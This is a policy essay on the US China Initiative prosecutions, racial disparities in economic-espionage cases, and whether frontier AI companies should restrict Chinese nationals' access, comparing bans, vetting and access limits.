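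Sessions also named universities as targets of Chinese espionage. Universities have few secrets to steal, because academics make their careers by publishing. Kim (2021) found that only 3% of prosecutions under the Economic Espionage Act, the main American law against stealing trade secrets, concerned academic or government research institutions. Kim carried out the study, *Racial Disparities in Economic Espionage Act Prosecutions*, with the Committee of 100, an organisation of prominent Chinese Americans.

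Prosecutors used other laws against professors. Federal agencies ask applicants for research grants to list their other posts and sources of money, and someone who leaves out a post at a Chinese university may have made a false statement to the government. If the agency then pays the grant, prosecutors can also allege wire fraud, which means using electronic communications to get money by deception. They have to show that the applicant knew the answer was false and that it could have influenced the agency's decision (the legal term is "material"), but not that any technology went to China.

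The National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, had begun writing to universities about such omissions. Andrew Lelling, the chief federal prosecutor in Massachusetts and a member of the initiative's steering committee, welcomed the effect of the letters. "You want a little bit of fear out there," he said, to make people aware of the problem. By June 2020, according to the journal *Science*, 54 scientists had lost their jobs because of the agency's inquiries. Agencies need disclosure rules because they cannot spot double funding or conflicts of interest that applicants conceal. But an omission is not evidence of spying, and an agency can often deal with it by correcting the record or withdrawing the grant.

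### Gang Chen, Anming Hu and Charles Lieber

Gang Chen, a Chinese-born American citizen, is an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who studies how heat moves through materials. FBI agents arrested him in January 2021. The main accusation was that he had failed to disclose connections with Chinese institutions when he applied for research money, according to AAJA Voices' *It won’t take long until it’s my turn*. A year later prosecutors dropped every charge. By most press accounts, officials at the Department of Energy, which had funded him, had told them he did not have to disclose those connections. *House drops effort to revive China Initiative* (Samson, 2026) reports that Chen described the 371 days in between as a living hell.

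Anming Hu, a Chinese-born Canadian citizen, taught at the University of Tennessee. US law restricts NASA's spending on joint work with China, and prosecutors accused Hu of hiding a post at a Beijing university so that he could get NASA grants. At his trial in June 2021, an FBI agent admitted giving Hu's university false information that linked him to the Chinese military. The jury could not agree on a verdict. In September, the judge acquitted Hu because he saw no evidence that Hu had meant to cheat NASA, which had received the research it paid for.

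The FBI had first suspected Hu of spying and turned to his paperwork when it found no evidence. Kim (2018), in *Prosecuting Chinese “Spies”*, calls this kind of case a pretextual prosecution. The classic example is Al Capone, the gangster convicted of tax evasion because prosecutors could not prove his murders. Few people object to that conviction, since Capone was almost certainly guilty of something worse. But if the original suspicion is mistaken, the lesser charge mainly punishes someone for having been suspected.

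Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist, differs from Chen and Hu in that he is not of Chinese heritage and the case against him held up. According to The Wire China, both he and Chen were accused of hiding ties to Chinese universities and money from them. In December 2021 a jury convicted Lieber of lying to investigators about his part in a Chinese talent scheme and of tax offences connected with the income. Some academics evidently did conceal Chinese money on purpose, but Lieber was not convicted of passing on any secrets.

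### How many defendants did prosecutors convict?

The Justice Department never defined a China Initiative case publicly, so outsiders had to work out which cases belonged to it. In December 2021 Eileen Guo, Jess Aloe and Karen Hao published a database of them in *MIT Technology Review*. They told The China Project, in *Inside the DOJ's China Initiative with the MIT Technology Review* (2021), that they started with the department's press releases and then found the court documents for each case, which did not always match the releases. They also added cases that officials had acknowledged but not listed, including Chen's.

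The reporters counted 77 cases against 148 individuals, of whom 130, or 88%, were of Chinese heritage. Only 19 of the cases included charges under the Economic Espionage Act, while 23 concerned research integrity, mostly undisclosed ties. Research-integrity cases rose from none in 2018 to 16 of the 31 new cases in 2020. After the reporters asked the Justice Department for comment, it removed 39 defendants from its own list.

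The 88% figure is weak evidence of racial profiling, though critics often cite it as proof. The department put cases into the programme because they had a connection with China, and some of the defendants were hackers and officials living there. Most people in such a group would be of Chinese heritage even if every prosecutor were fair. To detect bias, one would have to know how prosecutors treated similar suspects of other ancestries.

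The database is also the source of a much-quoted conviction rate of about a quarter. That rate isn't directly comparable with the usual federal rate of more than 90%, because it is a share of everybody charged, including people still awaiting trial and people in China who will probably never appear in an American court. Suppose prosecutors had convicted 37 of the 148 defendants and lost or dropped their cases against 12, while the other 99 were abroad or awaiting trial. They would have convicted 25% of everybody charged but 76% of those whose cases had ended.

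The higher figure would not be the true success rate either. Guilty pleas come quickly and contested cases take years, so counting only finished cases midway through a programme can make prosecutors look more successful than they are. The defendants abroad also matter. Kim points out that prosecutors who hope to arrest someone overseas usually keep the indictment secret, so that the suspect will still risk travelling. When prosecutors announce the charges instead, they may never have expected to have to prove them.

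### What Kim found

Kim did not rely on press releases to find his cases, because he expected prosecutors to publicise the ones that looked like Chinese espionage. His 2021 study found that the department had issued press releases about 83% of defendants with Chinese names but only 51% of those with Western names.

For his 2018 article, he searched the federal courts' online records for charges under the Economic Espionage Act from its passage in October 1996 to July 2015, and found 136 cases with 187 individual defendants. He treated these as a random sample of all such cases, although the search could not cover two court districts, including the one that contains Los Angeles, and missed at least 33 cases elsewhere, probably because of clerical errors.

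Court records seldom mention ancestry, so Kim used defendants' full names to classify them as Chinese, other Asian, Western or Arabic. He looked up ambiguous names in news reports and on Facebook, and a second researcher checked the results. This method identifies probable heritage but not birthplace or citizenship, and it can misclassify people who are adopted or who take a spouse's surname. Kim thought such errors would more often cause him to miss Asian defendants than to count others as Asian.

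Defendants of Chinese descent made up 17% of the total from 1997 to 2009 and 52% afterwards. The article is inconsistent about which period includes 2009. His 2021 study found a similar jump. The increase began around the time President Obama took office, about nine years before the China Initiative, so the programme cannot explain it.

Kim also counted defendants he called "possibly innocent", meaning that prosecutors never proved them guilty of a serious offence. They include people who were acquitted, had all charges dropped, or were convicted only of false statements or similar offences that arose from the investigation itself.

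| | 2018 article | 2021 study |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 1996 to mid-2015 | 1996 to 2020 |
| Defendants | 187 | 276 |
| "Possibly innocent", Chinese names | 21% | 25% |
| "Possibly innocent", Western names | 11% | 11% |
| Defendants who never came to court | Four fugitives, counted as guilty | 17 charged while abroad, left out |

The gap deserves attention, but it is based on few defendants. The 21% in the 2018 article represents ten people, and if prosecutors had convicted three more of them, the share would have been about 15%. The 2021 study covers many of the same cases, so it does not independently confirm the gap. Kim acknowledged that prosecutors sometimes drop charges against guilty people, for example in return for testimony or because a judge has excluded crucial evidence. The summary of the 2021 study nevertheless states that defendants with Asian names were more than twice as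 likely to be "falsely accused". The data cannot support that claim, because defendants whose guilt was not proven may still have been guilty.

Other differences in the 2021 study are just as hard to interpret. Convicted defendants of Chinese descent received an average of 27 months in prison, and those with Western names 12 months, but Kim could not account for the value of the stolen secrets. Judges refused bail to 8.2% of defendants of Chinese descent and 1.6% of those with Western names. Kim noted that only one of the 249 defendants on bail had fled, but judges had presumably released the people they considered least likely to flee, so that figure is weak evidence of what those kept in jail would have done.

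### What a disparity proves

The number of thieves whom prosecutors charge in any group depends on how many people could steal, what share of them do, and how likely a thief is to face charges:

charges = *N* × *r* × *d*,

where *N* is the number of people with access to trade secrets, *r* the share who steal and *d* the chance that prosecutors catch and charge a thief. Suppose that 10,000 people of Chinese heritage and 90,000 others work with trade secrets, and that prosecutors charge 50 from each group. People of Chinese heritage are then nine times as likely to face charges. They might steal nine times as often, or thieves among them might be nine times as likely to get caught. Both rates might also be three times as high. The charges alone cannot distinguish between these possibilities, and *N* itself is uncertain because nobody keeps a register of people with access to secrets.

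People of Chinese heritage may have offended at a higher rate than others. Chinese companies and officials have offered money and jobs for American technology, and they can most easily approach people who speak Chinese and have contacts in China. A higher rate would therefore reflect opportunity rather than inherited disloyalty. In Kim's 2021 study, 46% of defendants were accused of stealing for someone in China, compared with 42% for someone in the United States. If demand from China grew after 2009, the share of defendants with Chinese heritage would have grown even with investigators treating everyone alike.

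Biased selection is also plausible. Kim borrowed an argument from David Harris, a legal scholar who studied police stops of Black drivers. Police who expect one group to carry drugs search its members more, find more drugs on them, and take the result as proof that they were right, while offenders in other groups escape notice. President Obama's 2013 promise to do more against Chinese economic espionage gave investigators a reason to look harder for it.

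Bias explains the higher share of unproven charges better than a difference in offending does. If prosecutors accept weaker evidence against one group, more of those cases should fail. Kim's example is Xiaoxing Xi, a Chinese-born American physicist at Temple University in Philadelphia. In May 2015 armed agents arrested him for allegedly emailing the design of a secret device called a pocket heater to China. The drawings were of a different device that anyone could look up at the patent office, which prosecutors could have learned by asking him before the arrest. They showed him the drawings months later and dropped the charges.

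Charges can also fail for reasons other than bias. Prosecutors may bring a case early for fear that the suspect will leave for a country with no extradition treaty, as four defendants in Kim's first sample did. They may also drop a sound case to avoid revealing secret evidence. Both theories of the disparity could be right, since a real problem with Chinese recruitment would make a biased investigator more confident.

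Better data could separate the explanations:

- Records of every investigation, including those that ended without charges, would show what first drew attention to each suspect and how often suspicion proved correct in each group.
- Companies could compare thefts detected by methods that treat all staff alike, such as automatic alarms on bulk copying. This would give an estimate of *r* that did not depend on whom the FBI chose to watch.
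- Funding agencies could audit a random selection of grant applications and compare undisclosed ties to China with undisclosed ties to other countries.
- Prosecutors could assess files from which someone had removed names and countries. This would work for ordinary theft, but not for economic espionage, where the law makes a foreign government's role part of the offence.

The Justice Department holds much of the information on investigations, but outsiders cannot see it. Until they can, Kim's figures justify an inquiry into bias but do not establish how much bias there was.

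### A real threat under the wrong label

In *Criminalizing China* (Lewis, 2020), the legal scholar Margaret Lewis objected to grouping the cases under the label "China". The word conflated a government, a party, a nationality and an ethnicity, and officials spoke as though China itself were the criminal. American law forbids guilt by association, but she argued that the initiative had created "threat by association". She wrote that people and organisations connected with the Chinese government had clearly stolen trade secrets, and she did not accuse prosecutors of deliberately choosing defendants by ethnicity. She wanted programmes that named no country, and more precise language when a case did involve the Chinese state.

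Her argument explains how the programme could do harm even if each prosecutor acted in good faith, since an omission on a grant form looks more sinister in a list that also contains hacking and spying. The argument's weakness is that prosecutors could keep choosing the same kinds of suspects under a neutral name, and reporters would then find it harder to count the cases.

Matthew Olsen, the head of the department's national security division, ended the initiative on 23 February 2022, a month after the case against Chen collapsed. In *Countering Nation-State Threats*, Olsen (2022) said that prosecutors had acted on genuine security concerns, and he did not concede that they had been biased. But he accepted that grouping the cases together had helped create a "harmful perception" that the department applied a lower standard to people with ties to China. He also thought the loss of trust damaged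 security, because the Chinese government targets some of the communities whose help investigators need.

Olsen replaced the initiative with a strategy covering several hostile countries, including Russia, Iran and North Korea. In research-grant cases, his division would now consider whether the applicant had meant to deceive, whether the omission mattered, and whether the case affected national or economic security. Scientists who voluntarily corrected their records would be less likely to face prosecution. These tests address the problems in the Chen and Hu cases. Prosecutors continued to pursue theft connected with China after the change, and charged Ding two years later.

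In September 2025 the House Appropriations Committee voted 34 to 28 for a spending package with instructions to restore the China Initiative's policies. Representative Tom Cole defended the instructions as necessary to stop Chinese theft of technology. Samson reported that legislators removed the instructions in January 2026, after 82 groups backed a letter opposing them.

Some lawyers believe the government has revived the practice without the name. "I think now we are clearly in an era of China Initiative 2.0," Robert Fisher, a former federal prosecutor who defended Chen, told a panel in June 2026 (Seth, 2026, *‘China Initiative 2.0’*). Fisher described a large increase in investigations of researchers with links to China, most of which had not led to charges. He is well placed to notice such a change, but he mainly sees people who need a defence lawyer, and nobody has published a count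 that would test his impression. Clay Zhu, another lawyer on the panel, said the authorities had moved from criminal cases to less visible civil enforcement (NextShark, *Trump’s crackdown on Chinese researchers is China Initiative 2.0, lawyers say*).

Prosecutors have still brought some criminal cases. Youhuang Xiang, a researcher at Indiana University, spent four months in detention over accusations that he had smuggled *E. coli* samples and concealed his membership in the Chinese Communist Party. He pleaded guilty in April 2026, and the government deported him to China.

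### Fear and departures among scientists

The best-known measurement of the programme's effects is a survey by Yu Xie and colleagues, published in 2023 as *Caught in the Crossfire*. Between December 2021 and March 2022, they surveyed 1,304 researchers of Chinese descent at American universities. Of these, 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers, 42% were afraid to conduct research, and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had held federal grants, 45% intended to avoid applying for more. Yet 89% said they wanted to contribute to American leadership in science.

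Respondents chose to take part, and frightened researchers may have been more eager to do so. The survey also coincided with the end of Chen's case and followed a rise in violence against Asian Americans during the pandemic, so the initiative was not the only possible cause of respondents' fear.

In a 2021 survey of 1,949 respondents by the Committee of 100 and researchers at the University of Arizona, 51% of scientists of Chinese descent reported considerable fear or anxiety about government surveillance, compared with 12% of other scientists. Pressures that affected all academics could not explain a gap that large.

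Samson blames the initiative for faster departures of Chinese-born scientists, with the number leaving each year rising from 900 in 2010 to more than 2,600 in 2021. But that comparison starts eight years before the programme did. Over the same period, more Chinese-born scientists were working in the United States, and Chinese universities were offering better laboratories and salaries. *Reverse Brain Drain?*, a 2024 research brief from Stanford University, gives a more informative figure. It reported that departures rose by 75% after the initiative began, and that two thirds of those who moved went to China. The timing suggests that the programme contributed, although the pandemic and worsening relations between the two countries came in the same years. Even a modest effect would matter to AI companies, because many leading researchers in the field studied in China.

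*The Impact of US–China Tensions on US Science* (2024), by Ruixue Jia and colleagues, came closer to isolating an effect on research itself. It compared American life scientists who had previously collaborated with scientists in China with those whose collaborators were in other countries. After the National Institutes of Health began its investigations in 2018, the scientists with Chinese collaborators became less productive than the comparison group, especially when the measure took account of citations. The drop was larger in fields that had relied more on the agency's funding and on collaboration with China. A general decline in science would not easily explain this pattern, but the pandemic may have disrupted work with China more than work with other countries.

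## Should nationality limit who works on frontier AI?

Prosecutors usually act after they suspect a theft, but employers and regulators can try to prevent one by restricting access to secrets. American law already bases some of these restrictions on nationality. In 2026 the US government came closer to applying such rules to AI companies. The Pentagon told a court that Anthropic's Chinese employees made the company riskier, and the Commerce Department briefly cut off every foreign person's access to Anthropic's most powerful models.

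### What the law already requires

The Export Administration Regulations are the main American rules on technology with both civilian and military uses. They treat showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. A company that would need a licence to send the technology to China therefore also needs one before showing it to a Chinese national on a work visa in California. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* explains that each application covers one person and includes a résumé, which officials check for signs that the technology might be diverted. The employee has to stay away from the controlled work until officials decide. Nationals of some partner countries can see certain technology without a licence, but Chinese nationals have no comparable exception.

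The deemed-export rules define a foreign person as someone who is not a citizen, a permanent resident or a protected person such as a refugee. Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, became a permanent resident the year before his first known upload from Google. Abdulrahman Alfozan, the Saudi engineer accused of bugging OpenAI, was also a permanent resident. The rules would not have restricted either of them.

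The International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which cover weapons and related technical data, are stricter, and officials have a policy of denying licences for Chinese nationals. AI companies cannot always predict whether a model's answer will count as weapons data. Just Security suggests that they may therefore have to keep Chinese nationals out of tests designed to draw out such answers, including some tests for chemical and biological risks, but not away from models in general.

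Even the arms rules do not always treat nationality as decisive. One provision lets foreign companies that hold American defence material share it with employees of other nationalities after screening them for "substantive contacts" with certain countries. These contacts include regular travel, continuing contact with a government's agents, and business ties.

Classified work requires a security clearance, which the government generally gives only to American citizens. Officials consider foreign influence, divided loyalties and money troubles, among other things. Having relatives abroad can count against an applicant but does not automatically disqualify them. Most work at frontier AI companies is not classified, so most of their employees do not need clearances.

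Companies that handle export-controlled technology usually write a technology control plan, which sets out who may see what. The Commerce Department looks for six elements: management commitment, physical security, information security, staff screening, training and self-evaluation. An aerospace firm can record who opened a drawing, but an AI company needs more than file records because an unreleased model can produce controlled information that was never in a file. Just Security therefore recommends recording employees' prompts and the model's outputs.

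American law limits employers' ability to turn away people with a connection to China. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids discrimination by race or national origin, which includes birthplace and ancestry. The Supreme Court held in 1973 that the act does not in itself stop an employer from requiring American citizenship, but a rule that excluded Chinese citizens and admitted other foreigners would look much more like discrimination by national origin. Immigration law also bars employers from preferring citizens to refugees and many permanent residents, unless a law or government contract requires it. In 2023 the Justice Department sued the rocket company SpaceX, alleging that it had wrongly cited export rules to turn away refugees and people with asylum. The department dropped the case in 2025. A company that excluded Chinese nationals on its own initiative would take a serious legal risk,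 so a general ban would probably have to come from the government.

California, where most frontier AI companies have their headquarters, also regulates background checks. An employer that hires an outside firm to investigate someone must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry, get the person's written permission and let them request a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, an organisation that works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that these requirements can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a candidate should not see a counterintelligence assessment.

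Lyons has a point if the report would expose a source, but the right to a copy of it also lets an innocent person correct a mistake. Just Security proposes that the government keep the sensitive information and give the company only a recommendation. Under that arrangement, a rejected employee would need a way to appeal to someone who could see the evidence.

### The Pentagon's argument about Anthropic's staff

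In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its model Claude for lethal autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. On 3 March Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, designated the company a supply chain risk, a label Congress created for suppliers whose products an adversary might sabotage. Anthropic sued. In a court filing that month, the Pentagon argued that Anthropic's Chinese employees increased the risk because China's National Intelligence Law could oblige them to help Chinese intelligence. The Pentagon accepted that other AI companies had similar staff, but said those companies' leadership offset the risk.

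The comparison with other companies weakens the argument about nationality. If good leadership can offset the risk from Chinese staff, the Pentagon's real objection was to Anthropic's leadership. An executive's good relations with the Pentagon would not stop an engineer from copying files. Better security might prevent that, but that is a reason to compare the companies' security, regardless of their employees' nationality.

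Judge Rita Lin blocked the designation on 26 March. Her opinion, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), does not discuss foreign staff or the National Intelligence Law. It records that the Pentagon had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs Anthropic's government business, testified that nobody had told him of a supply chain risk from the company, "its employees" or its products, and the Pentagon offered no evidence to contradict him. This is only modest reassurance about the staff, because a facility clearance allows a company to do classified work but does not clear each employee.

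Lin also quoted the Pentagon memo's summary of why the risk had grown. It listed Anthropic's contract terms, its alleged demand for a say in military operations, its statements to the press and an executive's questions about one operation, but it did not include Chinese employees.

In August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She concluded in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) that Anthropic differed from other suppliers only in having asked questions and publicly explained its refusal. Employing Chinese nationals would not have set it apart, since the Pentagon itself said that Anthropic's competitors did so too.

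Evidence about a particular employee could have made a stronger case. Lin read the law as aimed at covert acts such as sabotage, and by August the government's main remaining worry was that Anthropic might supply a "poisoned" update. A foreign agent on the training team could try to do that. But the Pentagon and its contractors test each new model before they use it, and Anthropic cannot alter a model once it runs on their systems. These safeguards work against a saboteur of any nationality, although tests might miss a well-hidden fault.

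### An offer of vetting, then a ban on every foreign person

In the spring, the White House considered barring foreign employees from frontier models, but industry objections kept the idea out of an executive order on 2 June, according to Just Security, which cites The Information.

Days later the government offered companies help with vetting as part of its June directive on military AI, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies had 120 days, or until about the start of October, to form partnerships with "willing" companies, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*. The help could also include intelligence about threats and joint tests of a company's defences. Government vetting could be useful because an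 employer can check an applicant's degree but is unlikely to discover a hidden link to a foreign intelligence service.

On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person, anywhere in the world, access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

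The dispute behind the letter was about a method of bypassing Fable's safeguards, not spies on the staff. Rozenshtein (2026) recounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that a company that worked with both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had found the method. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the method had revealed only a few minor software vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. Even if Sacks was right, a flaw that customers could exploit was a poor reason to lock out employees because of their citizenship. Rozenshtein warned that a control on the weights could bar some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problem.

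The legal basis was unusual too. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department relied partly on a rule against diverting technology to foreign military intelligence. That rule concerns particular countries, including China and Russia, but the letter also applied to Canadians and Britons. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department had advised companies that giving foreigners remote access to software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests legislators did not think existing law covered it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter.

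The government would have a stronger legal case for restricting foreign employees' access to model weights. Rozenshtein considers weights the clearest fit for export law because they are the technology itself. A customer who chats with a model never receives its weights.

On 26 June a second letter exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but not for Fable 5. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June but set no general rule, so it could send a similar letter to any developer at any time.

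Less is known about what the companies do on their own. They do not publish how many foreign nationals they employ, and Jacob Coxon's account of their vetting conflicts with earlier press reports. The SL5 Standard published in May proposes stricter vetting for employees with greater access.

### What the National Intelligence Law requires

China's National Intelligence Law took effect in June 2017. Article 7 requires Chinese organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep what they know about it secret. Article 14 allows intelligence agencies to demand such help. The law also requires the agencies to respect human rights, but someone who refused a request would have little hope of enforcing this duty in a Chinese court.

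The penalties are for people who obstruct intelligence work. They range from a warning to 15 days' detention, with prosecution in serious cases. The text does not make clear whether simply declining to help counts as obstruction.

On a plain reading, Article 7 applies to a Chinese national in San Francisco, even one with American permanent residence, because it does not limit the duty to citizens living in China. It does not apply to Chinese-born people who have become American citizens, because China does not recognise dual nationality and treats them as having lost their Chinese citizenship. It also does not apply to people of Chinese heritage who were never Chinese citizens. Chinese police cannot arrest anyone in San Francisco, so China can enforce the duty mainly against people who travel to China, need to renew a Chinese passport, or have family or property in China.

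The law is good evidence that the Chinese government claims a right to its citizens' help, but not that any AI company's employee has received a request or would agree to one. It may also add little to the danger. Before the law existed, Larry Wu-tai Chin passed CIA documents to China for about 30 years, and an agency willing to threaten someone's parents could do so without the law.

### Pressure through relatives

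Chinese officials have put pressure on people in the United States through their families. In 2017 they had Xu Jin's elderly father flown to the United States to persuade Xu, a former Chinese official living in New Jersey, to return and face corruption charges. The following year someone left a note at Xu's house saying that his wife and children would be all right if he went back and spent ten years in prison. A Brooklyn jury convicted three men in 2023 for their parts in the campaign.

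In early 2018 Chinese police detained more than 20 relatives of Gulchehra Hoja, a Uyghur journalist in Washington who worked for Radio Free Asia, a broadcaster funded by the American government. They did this even though she is an American citizen and so had no duty under China's National Intelligence Law.

These cases involved a fugitive and a critic of the government. In the best-known technology cases, money and ambition played a larger role. Xu Yanjun, the Chinese intelligence officer convicted in 2021, arranged for a GE Aviation engineer to give a paid talk in Nanjing. Ding apparently wanted to run his own company. Chinese agencies may still threaten engineers' families without it becoming known, since a frightened employee may tell nobody.

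Chinese agencies do look for recruits among Chinese-born engineers. In 2022 a jury in Chicago convicted Ji Chaoqun, a Chinese national who had come to the city as a student, of acting as a Chinese agent. His handlers had asked him for biographical information on engineers and scientists in the United States whom they might recruit. The case supports the Pentagon's concern better than the text of the law does, because it shows what an agency actually did.

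How vulnerable a person is to such pressure depends less on their nationality than on the family and property they still have in China. A Chinese-born American whose parents live in Shanghai may be easier to threaten than a Chinese national whose close family has emigrated. Employers can also make the pressure more effective if employees expect to lose their jobs for admitting that an official has contacted their parents. Those employees have a reason to keep quiet, and the official can then threaten to reveal the contact.

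### Most members of a riskier group are innocent

Suppose an AI company has 2,000 employees, 300 of them Chinese nationals, and three of the 2,000 are spies. These numbers are invented.

| Group | Employees | Spies | Rate | Innocent employees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese nationals | 300 | 2 | 1 in 150 | 298 |
| Everyone else | 1,700 | 1 | 1 in 1,700 | 1,699 |

The rate of spying is about 11 times higher among the Chinese nationals, but 298 of the 300 are innocent. Dismissing all 300 would remove two spies, along with 149 innocent people for each, and would leave the third spy, who is not a Chinese national, in place.

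The company could instead allow only 40 people direct access to its model weights. Everyone else could still use the models but not copy them. If the company chose the 40 at random, each spy would have a 2% chance of being among them, so on average 0.06 spies would have access. Vetting that caught half of all spies would reduce that average to 0.03.

| Policy | Spies with access to the weights, on average | Innocent people who lose their jobs |
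|---|---|---|
| Everyone has access | 3 | 0 |
| Ban on Chinese nationals, access for everyone else | 1 | 298 |
| Access for 40 people, without vetting | 0.06 | 0 |
| Access for 40 vetted people | 0.03 | 0 |
| Access for 40 vetted people, none of them Chinese nationals | 0.01 | 0 |

Limiting access to 40 people reduces the risk far more than the ban does, and nobody loses a job. The last row is the best argument for taking nationality into account. About six of the 40 places would otherwise have gone to Chinese nationals, and excluding them reduces the remaining risk by more than half. If any spy with access would certainly steal a model worth $5 billion, that reduction is worth about $90 million. A company might reasonably think this justifies denying six people access.

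That gain depends entirely on the assumption that Chinese nationals are 11 times as likely to be spies, and nobody has measured the real ratio. If it were one to one, excluding them would achieve nothing. The ratio would also change once the rule was in place, because an intelligence agency that knew about the rule could recruit someone with a different passport.

The example also overstates the benefit of access limits because it assumes that people are picked at random for the 40 jobs, when a spy would try to get one of them. Access limits would do less to protect algorithmic secrets, because researchers need to know a good deal about each other's work.

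### The loss of talent

American AI companies would lose many of their researchers under a ban, though the usual figures do not show exactly how many. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimated that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated, according to Just Security. That group includes naturalised Americans and people from friendly countries.

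MacroPolo found that 38% of top AI specialists in the United States took their first degrees in China, based on authors with papers accepted in 2022 at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Just Security describes the 38% as a share of everyone who published at NeurIPS 2024 and other leading conferences, up from 29% five years earlier. This seems to mix MacroPolo's US and worldwide figures. The share of authors worldwide who had studied in China rose from 29% in 2019 to 47% in 2022, while the share among authors in the United States rose from 27% to 38%.

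Just Security states that 72% of China-educated AI researchers work at American institutions, which looks too high. MacroPolo found that about 42% of the 2022 authors worked in the United States. If 38% of that group had studied in China, those researchers made up about 16% of all the authors and roughly a third of the China-educated ones.

These figures suggest that a ban on Chinese nationals would remove a considerable part of the research workforce, although none of them is a count of Chinese nationals. A rule that covered everyone educated in China would remove much more.

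Some of the people removed by a sudden nationality ban would go to competitors. China recruits researchers through state schemes such as Qiming, and President Xi Jinping wants the country to have an advantage in competing for talent by 2035. A dismissed researcher could take years of knowledge about training methods to a company in Beijing without copying any files, and confidentiality agreements would be hard to enforce there. The ban could therefore spread more algorithmic secrets than the spies it was meant to stop. It would also alarm people it did not cover, since surveys have already found widespread fear among scientists of Chinese descent.

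Supporters of a ban can fairly argue that it is feasible, since the United States has long built missiles and nuclear weapons with few or no Chinese nationals on the secret work and has remained ahead in both. But weapons programmes developed under those rules and trained their staff accordingly, while frontier AI companies would have to replace experienced people in the middle of a close competition. Gradually restricting new hires for a few sensitive jobs would do less damage than a general ban.

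### A ban, vetting or limits on access

The three approaches fail in different ways, as the rough judgements below show.

| Situation | Ban on Chinese nationals | Individual vetting | Access limits for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding's uploads from Google | Would have kept him out | Probably would have missed him when Google hired him | Might have stopped or exposed him |
| A spy for another country | No effect | Might find suspicious contacts | Reduces what the spy can take |
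| An employee who comes under pressure after joining | No effect unless the employee is a Chinese national | Useful only if the company repeats it | Reduces what the employee can take |
| A researcher who memorises a method | Stops only Chinese nationals | Might find a motive | Helps only if few people know the method |
| Main cost | Loss of talent, discrimination | Intrusion, mistakes, delay | Slower research |

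A ban has the advantage of being simple. A skilled liar can get through an interview but cannot easily change citizenship, and vetting has a mixed record against spies. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed two polygraph tests while he was selling secrets to Moscow. But Ames was born in Wisconsin, so a nationality rule would not have excluded him either.

The case is strongest for starting with access limits, because they do not require anyone to guess who the spy is. They also protect innocent employees. If records show that only five people opened a file, investigators have less excuse to suspect everyone with a Chinese surname.

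Vetting is more useful for the few people who need the secrets to do their jobs, because access limits can't keep the secrets from them. Just Security recommends scaling it to the harm an employee could do. Most staff would go through only basic checks of legal status and government watch lists. People who query unreleased models or test them for dangerous abilities would be asked about travel, foreign contacts and business ties. Those who could move the weights or disable a model's safeguards would go through something close to a security clearance process, with continuing checks.

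Such a system can still affect Chinese-born employees more than others because they are more likely to have relatives in China. The search that led to Wen Ho Lee may have had the same effect. A company could limit the damage by asking what a contact knows or wants instead of counting contacts, explaining refusals where it can, and recording how often people in each group fail.

Nationality would still matter where the law requires it, as in tests likely to produce weapons data. Beyond that, the case for excluding Chinese nationals is strongest for the few jobs with direct access to weights, and even there it depends on a difference in risk that nobody has measured. If the government wants such a rule, it should publish the evidence for that difference as far as it safely can, name the jobs the rule covers and let individuals apply for exemptions, none of which the Commerce letter of 12 June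 did.
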